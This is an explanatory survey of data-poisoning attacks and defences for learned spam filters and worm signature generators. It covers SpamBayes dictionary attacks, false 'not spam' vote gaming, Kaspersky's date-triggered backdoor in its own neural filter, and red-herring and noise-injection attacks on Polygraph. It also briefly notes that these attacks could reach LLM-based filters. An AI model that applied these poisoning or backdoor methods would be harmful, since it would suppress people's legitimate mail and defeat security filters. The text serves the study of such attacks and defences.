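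The 2010 rerun also found a stronger effect than the paper had, with attack messages making up only 1 per cent of the training set. An attacker who guessed 30 per cent of the words changed the verdict on 70 per cent of the targets, but most of these became "unsure" and only 5 per cent of all targets were classed as spam. To get most targets classed as spam, the attacker had to know nearly all the words. So how much the contractor gains from guessing 30 per cent of the words depends on what the client's mail program does with unsure messages.

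Averages over random targets also hide how much easier some emails are to block than others. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make this criticism of targeted poisoning research in general in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* They argue that researchers should judge attacks by the hardest targets, and that defenders should identify and protect the most vulnerable items. In the SpamBayes experiments, some targets stayed in the inbox despite the attack, so a 60 per cent average doesn't give the contractor's chance of blocking a specific bid.

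### The same attack on election email

Some emails are easy to guess because they follow a template. Jonker, Mauw and Schmitz (2017), in *Reverse Bayesian poisoning*, tried to suppress messages from Helios, an online voting system that emails each voter an invitation containing a login and password. A voter who never sees that email cannot vote, and Helios does not follow up when someone fails to vote.

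The researchers used Bogofilter, a spam filter that learns in a similar way to SpamBayes. They trained it on 11,000 messages from a version of the Enron collection with added spam, then fed it up to 50 attack messages, one at a time. These alternated words from the Helios templates with words typical of spam. After each attack message, they tested the filter on 12 genuine Helios messages from four fictional elections.

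The spam scores of the genuine messages rose sharply after only a few attack messages, and some passed Bogofilter's 99 per cent threshold for spam. The attack was less effective with a larger training set, but even with the full collection, fewer than 50 attack messages were sometimes enough.

Each attack message was 115 words long, the average length of a genuine Helios email, so neither a size check nor a limit on tokens would have stopped it. Jonker and colleagues call their method crude and expect that an attacker could do better. However, they tested one filter in isolation and assumed that the victim would mark every attack message as spam. The attack could also fail if voters noticed that their invitations hadn't arrived, or if election officials told them to check their spam folders.

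### Rejecting messages that do damage

Nelson and colleagues proposed two defences. The first, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests each message before the filter learns from it. The defender trains one small filter without the message and another with it, then compares their errors on messages with known labels. If the message causes many more errors, the defender leaves it out of the training set.

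In the original test, the researchers trained the small filters on 20 messages, tested them on 50, and averaged the results over five random samples. A single message visibly affects such a small training set, but its effect would be too small to notice among 10,000. They tried RONI on 120 ordinary spams and on 15 copies each of seven versions of the dictionary attack. Every attack message reduced the number of correctly recognised legitimate emails by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam reduced it by more than 4.4. A cut-off between the two values caught all the attack messages and rejected none of the ordinary spam.

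The separation was clean, but the test was small, and the researchers called it preliminary. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters (2025)* still describes RONI as blocking dictionary attacks completely. In the Berkeley group's larger 2010 test, RONI again rejected every dictionary message, but this time it also rejected about 3 per cent of harmless mail. When there was no attack, training the filter only on messages RONI had accepted lowered the share of legitimate mail it classified correctly from 97 to 95 per cent. It also raised the share of spam caught from 80 to 87 per cent, apparently because some ordinary messages had been confusing the filter.

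RONI failed against the focused attack because the defender can test a message's effect only on emails already received, and the target hasn't arrived yet. A message full of a competitor's product names has little effect on how the filter classes those emails, but it makes the filter more likely to block the competitor's bid later. In the 2010 test, RONI removed 7 per cent of the attack messages when the attacker guessed a tenth of the target's words and 25 per cent when the attacker knew them all. Even in the second case, the filter classed 66 per cent of the targets as spam, compared with 86 per cent without RONI.

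The defence also takes a lot of computation. Testing one message on five samples means training at least five extra filters, or 50,000 for a training set of 10,000 messages. In the 2010 experiments, RONI increased training time about a hundredfold, though the researchers hadn't optimised the program. They also warned that RONI might reject new kinds of spam from the training set, because these can look more like legitimate mail than like older spam. The filter would then fail to learn the new spam that its operator retrains it to catch.

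RONI had similar problems in later studies of other systems. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning (2018)* tested it in federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on their own data and send in only their updates. The task was to recognise handwritten digits, and participants held different digits. RONI gave a negative score, which meant rejection, to every participant except the honest one with the digit 1. The defender's test data contained all the digits in equal numbers, so honest participants looked harmful only because their data differed from it.

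RONI also needs clean messages to start from. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses (2018)* points out that these may be expensive or impossible to collect, and that a defender with plenty of them could train the filter on those alone. If an attacker contaminates them, the test becomes unreliable. According to *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions (2022)*, the choice of samples affects both how many bad items such a test finds and how many good ones it wrongly flags, yet RONI has no rule for choosing them.

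*When Does Machine Learning FAIL? (2018)* tested a version of RONI that needs no clean test set and a new variant, target-aware RONI (tRONI), which starts from a misclassified item and searches for the training examples that caused the error. The attack, StingRay, spreads its effect over many poisoned examples so that each does little harm. On an Android malware classifier, RONI often failed to finish in the time allowed. In 97 successful attacks where it did finish, it found no poisoned examples, while tRONI corrected 15 per cent of the resulting errors. On a system that predicts which software flaws criminals will exploit, RONI again corrected no errors, and tRONI corrected 40 per cent, but the model lost about a third of its performance with tRONI.

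*On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping (2020)* notes that a defender using tRONI must already know which item the attacker wanted the model to misjudge. For email, this means tRONI can help investigate an attack only after the filter has misjudged a message. For example, a client who found a missing bid in the spam folder could use it to look for the messages responsible.

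### Moving the thresholds

The other defence, dynamic thresholds, lets the filter learn from the attack messages and then adjusts the scores at which it classifies a message as ham or spam. A dictionary attack raises the scores of legitimate mail but tends to raise those of spam too. If spam still scores higher than legitimate mail, new thresholds could separate the two again.

Nelson and colleagues trained SpamBayes on half the training set and used it to score the other half. For each possible threshold t, they calculated

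g(t) = (spams scoring below t) / (spams scoring below t + legitimate messages scoring above t)

At a low threshold t, few spam messages score below t and many legitimate messages score above it, so g is close to 0. At a high threshold, g is close to 1. The researchers set the upper limit for legitimate mail where g reached 0.05 and the lower limit for spam where it reached 0.95. They also tried 0.10 and 0.90, which leaves a narrower range for "unsure".

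The filter never classed a legitimate email as spam, however many dictionary messages the attacker sent, and it marked only a moderate number as "unsure". But it also marked almost all the spam as "unsure", even when attack messages made up only 1 per cent of the training set. Presumably the scores of legitimate mail and spam had moved so close together at the top of the scale that only an extremely high threshold could protect the legitimate mail.

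If the mail program leaves unsure messages in the inbox, the user sees nearly all the spam, so the spammer has succeeded. If it moves them to a separate folder, the user has to search that folder for legitimate messages mixed in with the spam. Nelson and colleagues acknowledged that the defence had failed to separate spam from legitimate mail and said they were trying other thresholds.

### What the attacks need in practice

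All these attacks depend on the filter training on the attacker's messages. This happens if the filter trains on everything it receives, or if users label all their mail by hand. Bogofilter has an automatic mode in which it learns from its own classifications, and Jonker and colleagues note that in this mode it would train on the attack messages without any action by the user.

Many filters, however, learn only from their mistakes, so the attacker needs messages that the current filter misclassifies. Barreno thought these might not be difficult to write. But once the filter has learned from a few, it may recognise the rest as spam and stop learning from them. The SpamBayes experiments put the attack messages directly into the training set, so they don't measure this effect.

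The researchers also assumed that nobody removes the attack messages. Barreno thought only the most sophisticated users could realistically be expected to know which spam might damage their filter. He added that attackers could adapt their messages to get past simple checks of size or word frequency, but he didn't test this. Amedee Van Gasse, who replied to Mason on the SpamBayes list, thought he was already doing something like RONI intuitively when he trained his filter by hand. A person might well notice an email containing an entire dictionary, but the short messages in the Helios experiment would be much harder to pick out because they look like ordinary junk mail.

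Correcting false positives one by one repairs the filter slowly. In the example with 10,000 training messages, the word that had occurred in one spam and ten legitimate emails before the attack would have to appear in about 92 more legitimate emails before its score fell back to 0.5. Deleting the 101 attack messages and retraining would restore the score at once, provided the operator has kept the training mail and can identify the attack messages in it.

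The attacks tested in 2008 could block legitimate mail but could not directly get advertisements delivered. In *Misleading Learners* (2009), Nelson and colleagues added an attack that gets spam into the victim's inbox.

Finally, the experiments tested the learned filter on its own. SpamAssassin contains a learner of the same type, but combines its score with the results of many other tests. Barreno conceded that the overall effect on SpamAssassin might therefore be small, and neither he nor his colleagues measured it. Users can also whitelist a sender, so that the filter always accepts mail from that address. Jonker and colleagues recommend this for election email because it overrides every other test. Whitelisting works for senders the recipient expects, but a client cannot whitelist a bidder who has never written before.

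## False user reports at large mail providers

In the SpamBayes experiments, the attacker wrote the messages and the victim labelled them. At a large mail provider, an attacker can also supply labels, because anyone can open an account and use its buttons to report spam or mark messages in the spam folder as legitimate. A spammer who controls enough accounts can therefore get advertisements into the training data as ham, which a dictionary attack cannot do.

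### How clicks train the filter

According to *The War Against Spam*, a short paper by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen from about 2007, Google used these clicks in two ways. It combined them with the filter's own verdicts to count the spam and legitimate mail from each source, such as an internet address or a domain, and turned the counts into a reputation score. Mail from a source with a very low reputation went straight to the spam folder. Google also trained a classifier on messages that users had reported.

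Most users rarely click either button, and some never do. Clicks only correct mistakes, so the provider must guess which of the other messages the filter classified correctly. Taylor and colleagues point out that if fewer than half the recipients report a new kind of spam, most copies of it could enter the training set as legitimate mail. The problem is worse in the spam folder, because few people look there for legitimate messages. Google chose training messages using rules of thumb, and also used methods that learn from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones.

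"Not spam" votes are especially scarce. Zheleva, Kolcz and Getoor (2009), in *Trusting Spam Reporters*, studied a 30-day sample of reports to a large email provider. Each day, the provider received about 1.5 million spam reports but only 30,000 "not spam" votes. A spammer who casts false "not spam" votes therefore has few honest ones to compete with.

To cast false "not spam" votes, spammers add accounts they control to the mailing list, and these accounts vote for the messages that land in their spam folders. Suppose, for simplicity, that a sender's reputation is the share of its votes that are "not spam". If a mailing draws 2,000 spam reports and 40 honest "not spam" votes, the sender scores 2 per cent. If 3,000 controlled accounts also receive the mailing and vote "not spam", the score rises to 60 per cent. The sender's other mail benefits too, and if the provider trains its classifier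 on these votes, the next model may accept similar messages from other senders. This is a causative integrity attack in the Berkeley taxonomy, and it doesn't require the spammer to know which words the filter relies on.

The same accounts can also keep a rival's mail out of the inbox by reporting it as spam, provided they receive it. They can easily receive a newsletter, since anyone can subscribe. Personal mail is much safer, according to Zheleva and colleagues, because the attacker would have to receive and report a nearly identical message. They add that people disagree about bulk mail, and some report newsletters that others have asked for. A provider may therefore find it hard to tell a campaign of false complaints from ordinary ones.

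### What providers have observed

*Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) examined four months of data on users' votes about whether mail was spam at a large webmail provider. It found that spammers were using bots to control hijacked accounts, which sent spam and also voted "not spam" on spam they received. This "vote gaming attack" led the provider to treat some of the spammers' mail as legitimate, so they could keep sending from the same IP addresses for longer.

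Their detection method groups accounts into clusters and looks for those that take part in vote gaming. It found 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts with a false positive rate of 0.17 per cent. They report that it was nearly ten times as effective as existing clustering methods, which were designed to find bots that send spam from hijacked accounts.

If that low error rate is the share of honest accounts that the method wrongly flags, a provider with 100 million honest accounts would flag 170,000 of them. Ignoring those users' votes would do little harm, but suspending their accounts would be serious. The 1.1 million figure counts suspects and doesn't measure how much additional spam reached inboxes.

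Voting was one of several ways spammers countered sender reputation. *Mitigating spam using network-level features* (Ramachandran, 2011) describes other spammers who checked which of their addresses were blacklisted, or who sent mail from address ranges they had hijacked.

The best-known report of such an attack comes from Google. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". He counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

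This is good evidence that the attempts happened. Google can see who votes on what, unlike outsiders, and the earlier study had found the same behaviour in another period. But Bursztein's overview, written for a general audience, doesn't give the number of false votes or accounts, explain how Google established that the reports were malicious, or say whether any attempt changed what Gmail delivered. "At least four" covers only the attempts that Google noticed, and a successful attack may be harder to notice than a clumsy one. The repetition could mean that the spammers found the attack worthwhile, or just that false votes took little effort.

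Google also has reasons to be selective about what it discloses. A company benefits from showing that its filter faces sophisticated attackers, but loses if it admits that they succeeded or explains in detail how it caught them. Later articles that cite the Gmail case, including one by the security company Kaspersky, repeat Bursztein's account without independently confirming it.

There is less evidence of attacks on a rival's mail. Bursztein reports that Google had seen people abuse feedback systems to get legitimate content penalised, but neither of his examples shows anyone reporting a competitor's email as spam. In one, a group of users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app. The other is a black-market post about using Google to take out a competitor.

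### Giving some reporters more weight

One response is to give more weight to reports from users who have been right before than to reports from strangers. The filter company Cloudmark built its product on this idea. When a user reports a message, the software sends Cloudmark fingerprints, which are short numbers designed to stay the same when the message is slightly altered. Prakash and O'Donnell explained in *Fighting Spam with Reputation Systems* (2005) that Cloudmark blocks a fingerprint only after several trusted users have confirmed the report. Cloudmark then updates the reporters' scores based on their accuracy, as its *Reputation Based Approach for Efficient Filtration of Spam* describes.

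Cloudmark published few details of the calculation, so Zheleva and colleagues designed and tested a system of their own. Each user has a trust score between 0 and 1, and new users start at 0. If a user is among the first to report a message that the system comes to recognise as spam, the score changes to

trust + α(1 − trust)

If the user votes "not spam" on a message that the system has recognised as spam, it changes to

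trust − β·trust

A small α and a large β make trust slow to gain and quick to lose. A user can gain trust only once per period, such as a day, but loses some with every wrong vote. Only users with trust scores above a threshold θ count as trusted. When trusted users report a message, the system adds up their trust scores and treats the message as spam once the total passes a second threshold.

A new user who earns a reward every day and never makes a mistake needs at least

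log(1 − θ) / log(1 − α)

days to become trusted. With θ at 0.9 and α at 0.1, that is 22 days. The wait stops a spammer from opening accounts in the morning and using their votes in the afternoon, but honest newcomers have to wait just as long. Most of the reliable users in the study reported spam on only a few days a month. Someone who earned two rewards a month would need eleven months.

If β is 0.9, one wrong "not spam" vote cuts a user's score from 0.9 to 0.09, and the user needs another 21 rewards to recover. The mistake may not be the user's, since people disagree about bulk mail and the trusted group can be wrong.

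The researchers measured this trade-off in a simulation with 1,000 users, 15 per cent of them malicious. Malicious users reported more often than honest ones but voted correctly 30 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for honest users. The trust threshold was 0.9. The table shows the results for β = 0.9 and the minimum wait from the formula.

| α | Minimum wait for a new user | Malicious share of the trusted group | Share of honest users who are trusted |
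|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 days | 0% | 78% |
| 0.3 | 7 days | 4% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 4 days | 8% | 96% |

The strictest setting kept all of these simulated malicious users out of the trusted group, but it also excluded more than a fifth of the honest users. More patient attackers, who always reported correctly, got in even at that setting, although they made up less than 20 per cent of the group as long as they owned few of the provider's accounts. Once inside, they could stop reporting spam, which might leave too few trusted users reporting it to reach the spam threshold.

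Hijacked accounts are a bigger problem for this defence than new ones. If a bot takes over the account of someone who has reported spam reliably for years, the spammer gets that person's trust score, whereas the attackers in the simulation had to earn their own.

Zheleva and colleagues also tested the system on real reports, with no known attackers. They used a looser trust threshold of 0.3 and set α to 0.3, so a new account could become trusted after a day or two of rewarded reports. The spam threshold was 0.2 per cent of the number of trusted users. In the largest group studied, which had 34,803 users, about 230 accounts with the minimum trust could get a message blocked. Ramachandran and colleagues found far more suspect accounts than that, 1.1 million, though each of the 230 would first have to report some real spam early and correctly. Zheleva and colleagues recognised that spammers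 can do this by reporting their own mailings. They suggested rewarding a random selection of the early reporters, but in this test they rewarded only the first.

Requiring more reports to confirm a spam campaign makes the system harder to manipulate, but it then identifies fewer campaigns. When one report from any of the 34,803 trusted users was enough to flag a campaign, their reports identified 43.8 per cent of the spam campaigns that had got past the provider's existing filter. The share fell sharply when the system required several reports, because trusted users seldom reported the same campaign.

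In this system, a "not spam" vote can lower the voter's trust level but can't stop a message from being treated as spam. This makes the system immune to the vote gaming seen in practice, but it also means ignoring honest users who find legitimate mail in their spam folder. The researchers wanted to use "not spam" votes too, but honest ones are so rare that it is hard to learn which voters to believe.

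Giving less weight to unreliable reporters seems to protect legitimate senders from false complaints. *SocialFilter* (2009) compared two collaborative filters, SocialFilter and Ostra, under attack by spammers who reported honest senders and did not report each other. Ostra, which has no way to recognise false reports, blocked more legitimate mail as the number of false reporters grew. SocialFilter gives less weight to reporters whose reports disagree with other people's, and its false positives stayed very low. However, Ostra could block more of the spam.

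A simpler measure is to limit how much any one account can contribute to the training data. Bursztein recommends capping the number of examples per user, or giving each further report from the same user less weight. This stops a few hyperactive accounts from dominating the data, and has little effect on honest users unless they report a lot of spam. It doesn't stop an attacker with many accounts. If 1.1 million accounts each voted once a month, they would cast nearly 37,000 votes a day, more than all the "not spam" votes in Zheleva and colleagues' sample. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different datasets. Bursztein also observes that such limits encourage a black market in accounts and internet addresses.

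### Kaspersky's attack on its own filter

A provider that doesn't use clicks as labels avoids false votes, but outsiders can still influence its training data. Kaspersky tested this on DeepQuarantine, a neural network in its anti-spam product, and published the results in *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?* on its research site, Securelist. The network holds back suspicious emails while Kaspersky updates its other filters. The product then scans each email again and either blocks or delivers it.

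DeepQuarantine uses only technical headers: their order, the name of the sending program, and the Message-Id, a code that identifies each email. Kaspersky collects headers from customers who have agreed to share them and labels them with the verdicts of its main anti-spam engine.

The imagined attack works like the focused attack on SpamBayes. To keep a competitor's mail from Kaspersky's customers, the attacker sends them obvious spam whose headers imitate the competitor's, and the engine correctly labels it as spam. The attacker needs no access to Kaspersky's computers. He does have to know which features the network uses and where its training data comes from. (Kaspersky's article describes both, and also advises companies to be extremely careful about disclosing such details.)

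The researchers inserted imitation headers directly into the training data, in amounts from 0.1 to 10 per cent, rather than sending any spam. They compared three versions of the attack.

In the first, the attack messages' headers contained the competitor's domain and a random Message-Id of the right length. Once these messages made up more than 5 per cent of the training data, the network's output leaned strongly towards quarantining the competitor's real mail. For a training set of 100 million emails, an attacker would need over 5 million such messages, and Securelist expects that Kaspersky's monitoring would probably detect them.

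The second version was a backdoor. Some mail programs write the date and time into the Message-Id, so the researchers gave the imitation headers the date on which Kaspersky would release the new model. All the competitor's mail from that day would carry the same date and unknowingly trigger the backdoor. This attack required poisoning 0.1 per cent of the data, or 100,000 messages in 100 million. With 1 per cent, the network relied mostly on the date and also began to quarantine mail from other companies whose Message-Ids started with a date.

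An attacker is unlikely to know the release date, so for the third version the researchers chose a date one year later. The tests before release showed no sign of this attack. Securelist calls this the most dangerous outcome because the backdoor would be almost impossible to detect. But the article reports no test with mail from the later date, and a failed attack would have left no sign either. The backdoor would also have to survive a year of retraining.

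None of the attacks noticeably changed precision or recall (the share of all spam that the model catches), the two standard measures of quality. This is partly because of how companies test such models. Kaspersky draws its test data from the same stream as its training data, so the researchers put the same proportion of imitation headers into both. When a poisoned model flags those headers in the test, they count as correctly caught spam. Only the competitor's real emails count against it, and they are a tiny share of all mail.

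The attack might do less harm than the Securelist article suggests. The article warns that it could cut off a company's correspondence with Kaspersky's customers, but it also says that quarantined mail is scanned again and delivered unless a new rule blocks it. In most cases the attack would therefore delay the competitor's mail, which could still harm the competitor if the mail contained a bid with a deadline.

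Both kinds of attack could also work against a filter built on a large language model, if the provider trains that model further on its own mail. Whatever the model's design, false votes would add wrong labels to the training data, and messages with imitation headers would add correct but misleading ones. If the provider instead used a ready-made language model and never trained it on customers' mail, users' reports couldn't change the model, but it also wouldn't learn about new campaigns from them. The reports could still change the sender reputations that the provider uses alongside the model.

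### Comparing the new model with the old one

Kaspersky's remedy was to compare each new model with the previous one before release. Securelist describes several failed attempts at this comparison. On large samples, standard statistical tests were so sensitive to tiny changes that they found significant differences even between two models trained on clean data. On smaller samples, they often found no significant difference because the sample might not include any of the competitor's mail.

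The researchers then turned to the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far scores have to move to turn one distribution into another. For scores between 0 and 1, it is

W = ∫₀¹ |F_old(t) − F_new(t)| dt

where F(t) is the share of legitimate emails that a model scores below t. If one legitimate email in a thousand comes from the competitor, and poisoning raises the scores of those emails from 0.1 to 0.9, the distance is 0.001 × 0.8 = 0.0008. To find out how large a distance is normal, the researchers compared models trained on clean data from different periods.

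This test detected the first attack and the release-day backdoor without flagging clean models. It didn't detect the delayed backdoor, for which Securelist recommends a detailed audit of the training data. The article doesn't report how small a company's share of the mail has to be for the test to miss an attack on that company. A comparison with the previous model also assumes that model was clean.

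The test responds to any unusual change in the scores of legitimate mail. If a popular mail program adopts a new header format, the scores may shift without any attack. Someone then has to investigate before the new model can go into service, and the old model keeps running in the meantime. Taylor and colleagues observed that the content and sources of a phishing campaign, which tries to trick people into revealing passwords, can change every hour. A day's delay could therefore let a whole campaign through.

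Bursztein also recommends a "golden dataset", a fixed collection of attacks and normal mail that every new model must classify correctly before release. This test can reveal sudden damage to the model's classification of anything in the dataset, but a small competitor's mail probably won't be included. The dataset also becomes outdated as mail changes, so the provider has to keep adding recent messages and make sure their labels don't come from the same manipulated reports.

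## Misleading systems that learn worm signatures

Worms can compromise every vulnerable machine within hours or even minutes, as Li, Sanghi and colleagues note in *Hamsa* (2006), so defenders don't have the day that a mail provider can spend comparing a new model with the old one before releasing it. In the mid-2000s, researchers therefore tried to automate signature writing. Their programs monitored network traffic, collected infection attempts and derived a signature that filters elsewhere could use at once. Such a program may have to learn from only a few flows (a flow is the data that one machine sends another in a single connection), and the worm's author controls almost everything in the malicious ones.

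### How Polygraph learns a signature

Early signature generators such as Autograph looked for one long string of bytes shared by all copies of a worm. A polymorphic worm re-encodes itself for each new victim, so its copies may not share such a string. Polygraph, which Newsome and colleagues presented in 2005, relies on the bytes that the worm's author can't change. To take over a server, a worm has to trigger a flaw in the server's software, and this usually requires certain bytes in the request. The researchers looked at more than fifteen known flaws and found nearly all of them required such bytes. To exploit one flaw in the Apache web server, for example, a worm must send a web request with two "Host" lines, the second of which contains part of a memory address, but almost everything else in the request can vary.

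Polygraph relies on a separate classifier to sort flows into a suspicious pool, for those that look like attacks, and an innocuous pool, for ordinary traffic. It then extracts the tokens that recur in the suspicious pool. Its simplest signature is a conjunction, the set of all tokens that occur in every suspicious flow. A new flow matches if it contains all of them, in any order. A stricter version, the token subsequence, requires them to appear in a particular order.

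Polygraph can also build a Bayes signature, which gives each token t a score:

score(t) = log (share of suspicious flows containing t / share of innocuous flows containing t)

The filter adds up the scores of the tokens in a flow and blocks the flow if the total exceeds a threshold. Polygraph sets the threshold so that the signature matches no more than a chosen share of the innocuous pool.

Newsome and colleagues tested the signatures for the Apache flaw on 125,301 legitimate web requests.

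| Signature | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|
| Longest string common to all copies of the worm | 92.5% |
| Two bytes of the memory address | 0.008% |
| Bayes | 0.008% |
| Conjunction | 0.0024% |
| Token subsequence | 0.0008% |

The last three rows correspond to about ten requests, three requests and one request. None of the signatures in the table missed a copy of the worm. Three samples of the worm were enough to learn from, but signatures based on two samples missed every new copy, because any two samples also share some bytes by chance.

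The classifier may mistakenly put harmless flows, which the researchers call noise, in the suspicious pool. A single harmless flow can ruin a conjunction, since it probably lacks the tokens that the worm needs. Polygraph therefore sorts the suspicious flows into clusters and writes a signature for each. It starts with each flow in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose common tokens match the fewest innocuous flows. Bayes signatures don't need clustering, but they use only tokens that occur in at least a fifth of the suspicious pool, so they fail once noise exceeds 80 per cent. Polygraph's reputation for tolerating 80 per cent noise comes from this result, and the noise in that test consisted of ordinary requests picked at random.

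### Red herrings

A year later, Newsome, Karp and Song attacked their own system in *Paragraph* (2006). They assumed the suspicious pool contained only real worm samples, so every label was correct. Their attacks are therefore clean-label poisoning, which later researchers extended to backdoors in malware classifiers.

The 2005 paper had already warned that a worm could include tokens that it didn't need, wait for them to appear in the signature, and then leave them out. *Paragraph* calculates how much damage such decoy tokens, or red herrings, can do to a conjunction. Suppose the author chooses α decoy tokens, and each copy of the worm includes each of them with probability p. After Polygraph has collected s samples, the chance that a particular decoy occurs in all of them is p^s. On average, αp^s decoys therefore end up in the signature. The next copy of the worm matches only if it happens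 to contain all of these, which has a probability of p raised to that number. The share of new copies that the signature misses is

F(s) = 1 − p^(α·p^s)

(Strictly, the number of decoys in the signature varies around its average, but this makes hardly any difference to the results here.)

With 400 decoys and p = 0.995, the chance that a decoy occurs in all of the first 100 samples is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 0.61. The signature then contains about 242 decoys. The probability that a new copy includes all 242 is about 0.30, so the signature misses 70 per cent of new copies. After 500 samples, about 33 decoys remain in the signature, and it misses 15 per cent.

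The formula gives these miss rates for 400 decoys:

| Samples collected | p = 0.9 | p = 0.995 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | almost 100% | 85% | 33% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 70% | 30% |
| 500 | almost 0% | 15% | 22% |
| 1,000 | almost 0% | 1% | 14% |

A low p makes the early signatures useless, but the decoys soon drop out, whereas a high p lets fewer copies through at first but has a much longer-lasting effect. Even with the best p for a given number of samples, the worm needs about twice as many decoys as the learner has samples to keep the miss rate above half.

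Decoys are easy for an attacker to add. Newsome and colleagues used a real exploit against ATPhttpd, a small web server. The exploit already required 800 bytes of padding, enough for 400 two-byte decoys. They trained Polygraph on samples of this worm and tested each signature on 1,000 new samples. The miss rates agreed with the formula.

A second version, the dropped red herring attack, is more damaging but requires some coordination. At first, every copy of the worm contains all 400 decoys, so the signature requires all of them. Once the signature is in use, the worm leaves out one decoy, and the signature misses every copy until the learner finds a new sample and issues an update. The worm then leaves out the next decoy. For this to work well, the attacker has to find out when each new signature appears, whereas the randomised version requires no knowledge of the defence.

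The researchers modelled how such delays would affect an outbreak of a worm that scans the internet at random for a million vulnerable machines. The learner monitors 1,000 of the internet's 4.3 billion addresses, so about one scan in 4.3 million gives it a sample. Between samples, an unblocked worm infects about 0.1 per cent of the vulnerable machines it hasn't yet reached.

The paper assumes that Polygraph needs five samples without the attack, in which case the worm infected 4,990 machines. (The paper gives this as 0.0499 per cent of the total, but it is 0.499 per cent.) With the dropped red herring attack, Polygraph needed 400 samples, and by then the worm had infected 330,000 machines. The randomised attack with p = 0.999 led to 305,000 infections.

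The model assumes that every new signature reaches all machines instantly, which favours the defence. It also assumes a rather inefficient worm that wastes many scans on machines it has already infected. The result depends heavily on the number of monitored addresses. By the same formula, a learner monitoring 10,000 addresses would limit the dropped red herring attack to about 39,000 infections, although the worm's author could respond by adding more decoys.

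Clustering doesn't help against red herrings. If Polygraph puts all the samples in one cluster, the signature is the same as it would be without clustering. If it splits them into several clusters, each signature comes from fewer samples, which have at least as many decoys in common, so the signatures together miss at least as many new copies of the worm.

### The correlated outlier attack

Bayes signatures resist both kinds of red herring. A flow can match without containing every token, and the threshold depends on the innocuous pool, so decoys that never occur in that pool don't affect the threshold. Newsome and colleagues therefore looked for decoys that do occur in legitimate traffic.

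Suppose that 5 per cent of legitimate requests are of a type that contains ten distinctive tokens, and that other requests contain none of them. Each copy of the worm includes three of the ten, picked at random. Each of these tokens then occurs in 30 per cent of suspicious flows and 5 per cent of innocuous ones, a ratio of 6. Suppose also that the tokens the worm really needs occur in all suspicious flows and 0.008 per cent of innocuous ones, a ratio of 12,500. Adding the logarithmic scores amounts to multiplying these ratios:

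- A copy of the worm gets 12,500 × 6³, or 2.7 million.
- A legitimate request with all ten decoys gets 6¹⁰, or 60 million.

The legitimate request now gets a higher Bayes score than the worm, because the score treats the ten tokens as independent evidence although they always occur together in legitimate traffic. A threshold low enough to catch the worm also blocks 5 per cent of legitimate traffic, while one high enough to let those requests through misses every copy of the worm. Collecting more samples doesn't help, because the proportions stay the same.

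Polygraph sets its threshold to keep false positives within a permitted rate. In the 2005 tests, that rate was 0.001 per cent, so in this example Polygraph would let the worm through. If the operator tolerated more false positives, Polygraph would instead block legitimate requests of a type the attacker had chosen.

The attacker can't see the innocuous pool and has to guess how common the tokens are in it, but the guess can be quite inaccurate. In the example, the attack works as long as each decoy token occurs in less than about 8 per cent of innocuous traffic.

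Polygraph's designers suggested using old traffic for the innocuous pool, perhaps from a month earlier. An attacker who has just discovered a flaw then can't quickly fill the pool with harmless flows containing the tokens needed to exploit it. But the correlated outlier attack requires only that the pool contain the decoys. Newsome and colleagues point out that a patient attacker can invent decoys, send harmless traffic containing them, and wait for a flaw to exploit.

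### One decoy flow for every worm flow

Red herrings work even if every flow in the suspicious pool is a real infection attempt. An attacker who can also get other flows into that pool has more ways to mislead the learner. Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues tested one, which they call noise injection, in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (2006). In their scenario, each copy of the worm sends its target a decoy flow along with the real one. The decoy doesn't have to exploit anything, so the worm's author can fill it with whatever misleads the learner.

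Most of the classifiers proposed at the time would put both flows in the suspicious pool. Some generators used honeypots, machines set up to attract attacks, and treated everything sent to them as suspicious. Autograph would treat both flows as suspicious because they come from a machine that has been scanning. Other classifiers looked for unusual byte frequencies, which the decoy could copy from the worm.

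The attacker misleads the conjunction and token-subsequence signatures by giving each decoy some random strings from the worm flow it accompanies. Real worm flows share the necessary tokens, but a worm flow and its decoy share a longer and rarer set of bytes. Polygraph groups flows by their rarest match, so it tends to pair each worm flow with its own decoy. The resulting signature describes only that pair and fails to detect the next copy of the worm.

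To keep the worm's real tokens out of a Bayes signature, the attacker would have to push them below the 20 per cent minimum, which would take about five decoys per worm flow. Perdisci and colleagues found a method that needs fewer decoys. They filled the decoys with overlapping fragments of strings that occur in 5 to 20 per cent of legitimate requests, such as the name of a browser version. Polygraph learned each fragment as a separate token. A legitimate request containing the whole string then scored for every fragment, much as POPFile counted every repetition of a word.

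They trained their own version of Polygraph, whose code was not publicly available, on a suspicious pool of ten worm flows and ten decoys. The decoys made up half of this pool, far less than the 80 per cent noise that Polygraph could supposedly tolerate. The innocuous pool consisted of 100,459 web requests. At the highest threshold that still caught the worm, the Bayes signature blocked 11.74 per cent of the innocuous requests. At any higher threshold, it missed every copy of the worm.

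An operator could still use one of the other two kinds of signature, so the researchers also measured how often the attack defeated all three at once. They counted a Bayes signature as defeated if it caught the worm but also blocked more than 1 per cent of the innocuous pool. The suspicious pool contained five worm flows, each with one or two decoys, and the two sets of runs used different strings taken from legitimate traffic.

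| Signature defeated | First set, one decoy | First set, two decoys | Second set, one decoy | Second set, two decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 73% | 89% | 65% | 95% |
| Token subsequence | 60% | 73% | 40% | 90% |
| Bayes | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| All three | 44% | 62% | 20% | 85% |

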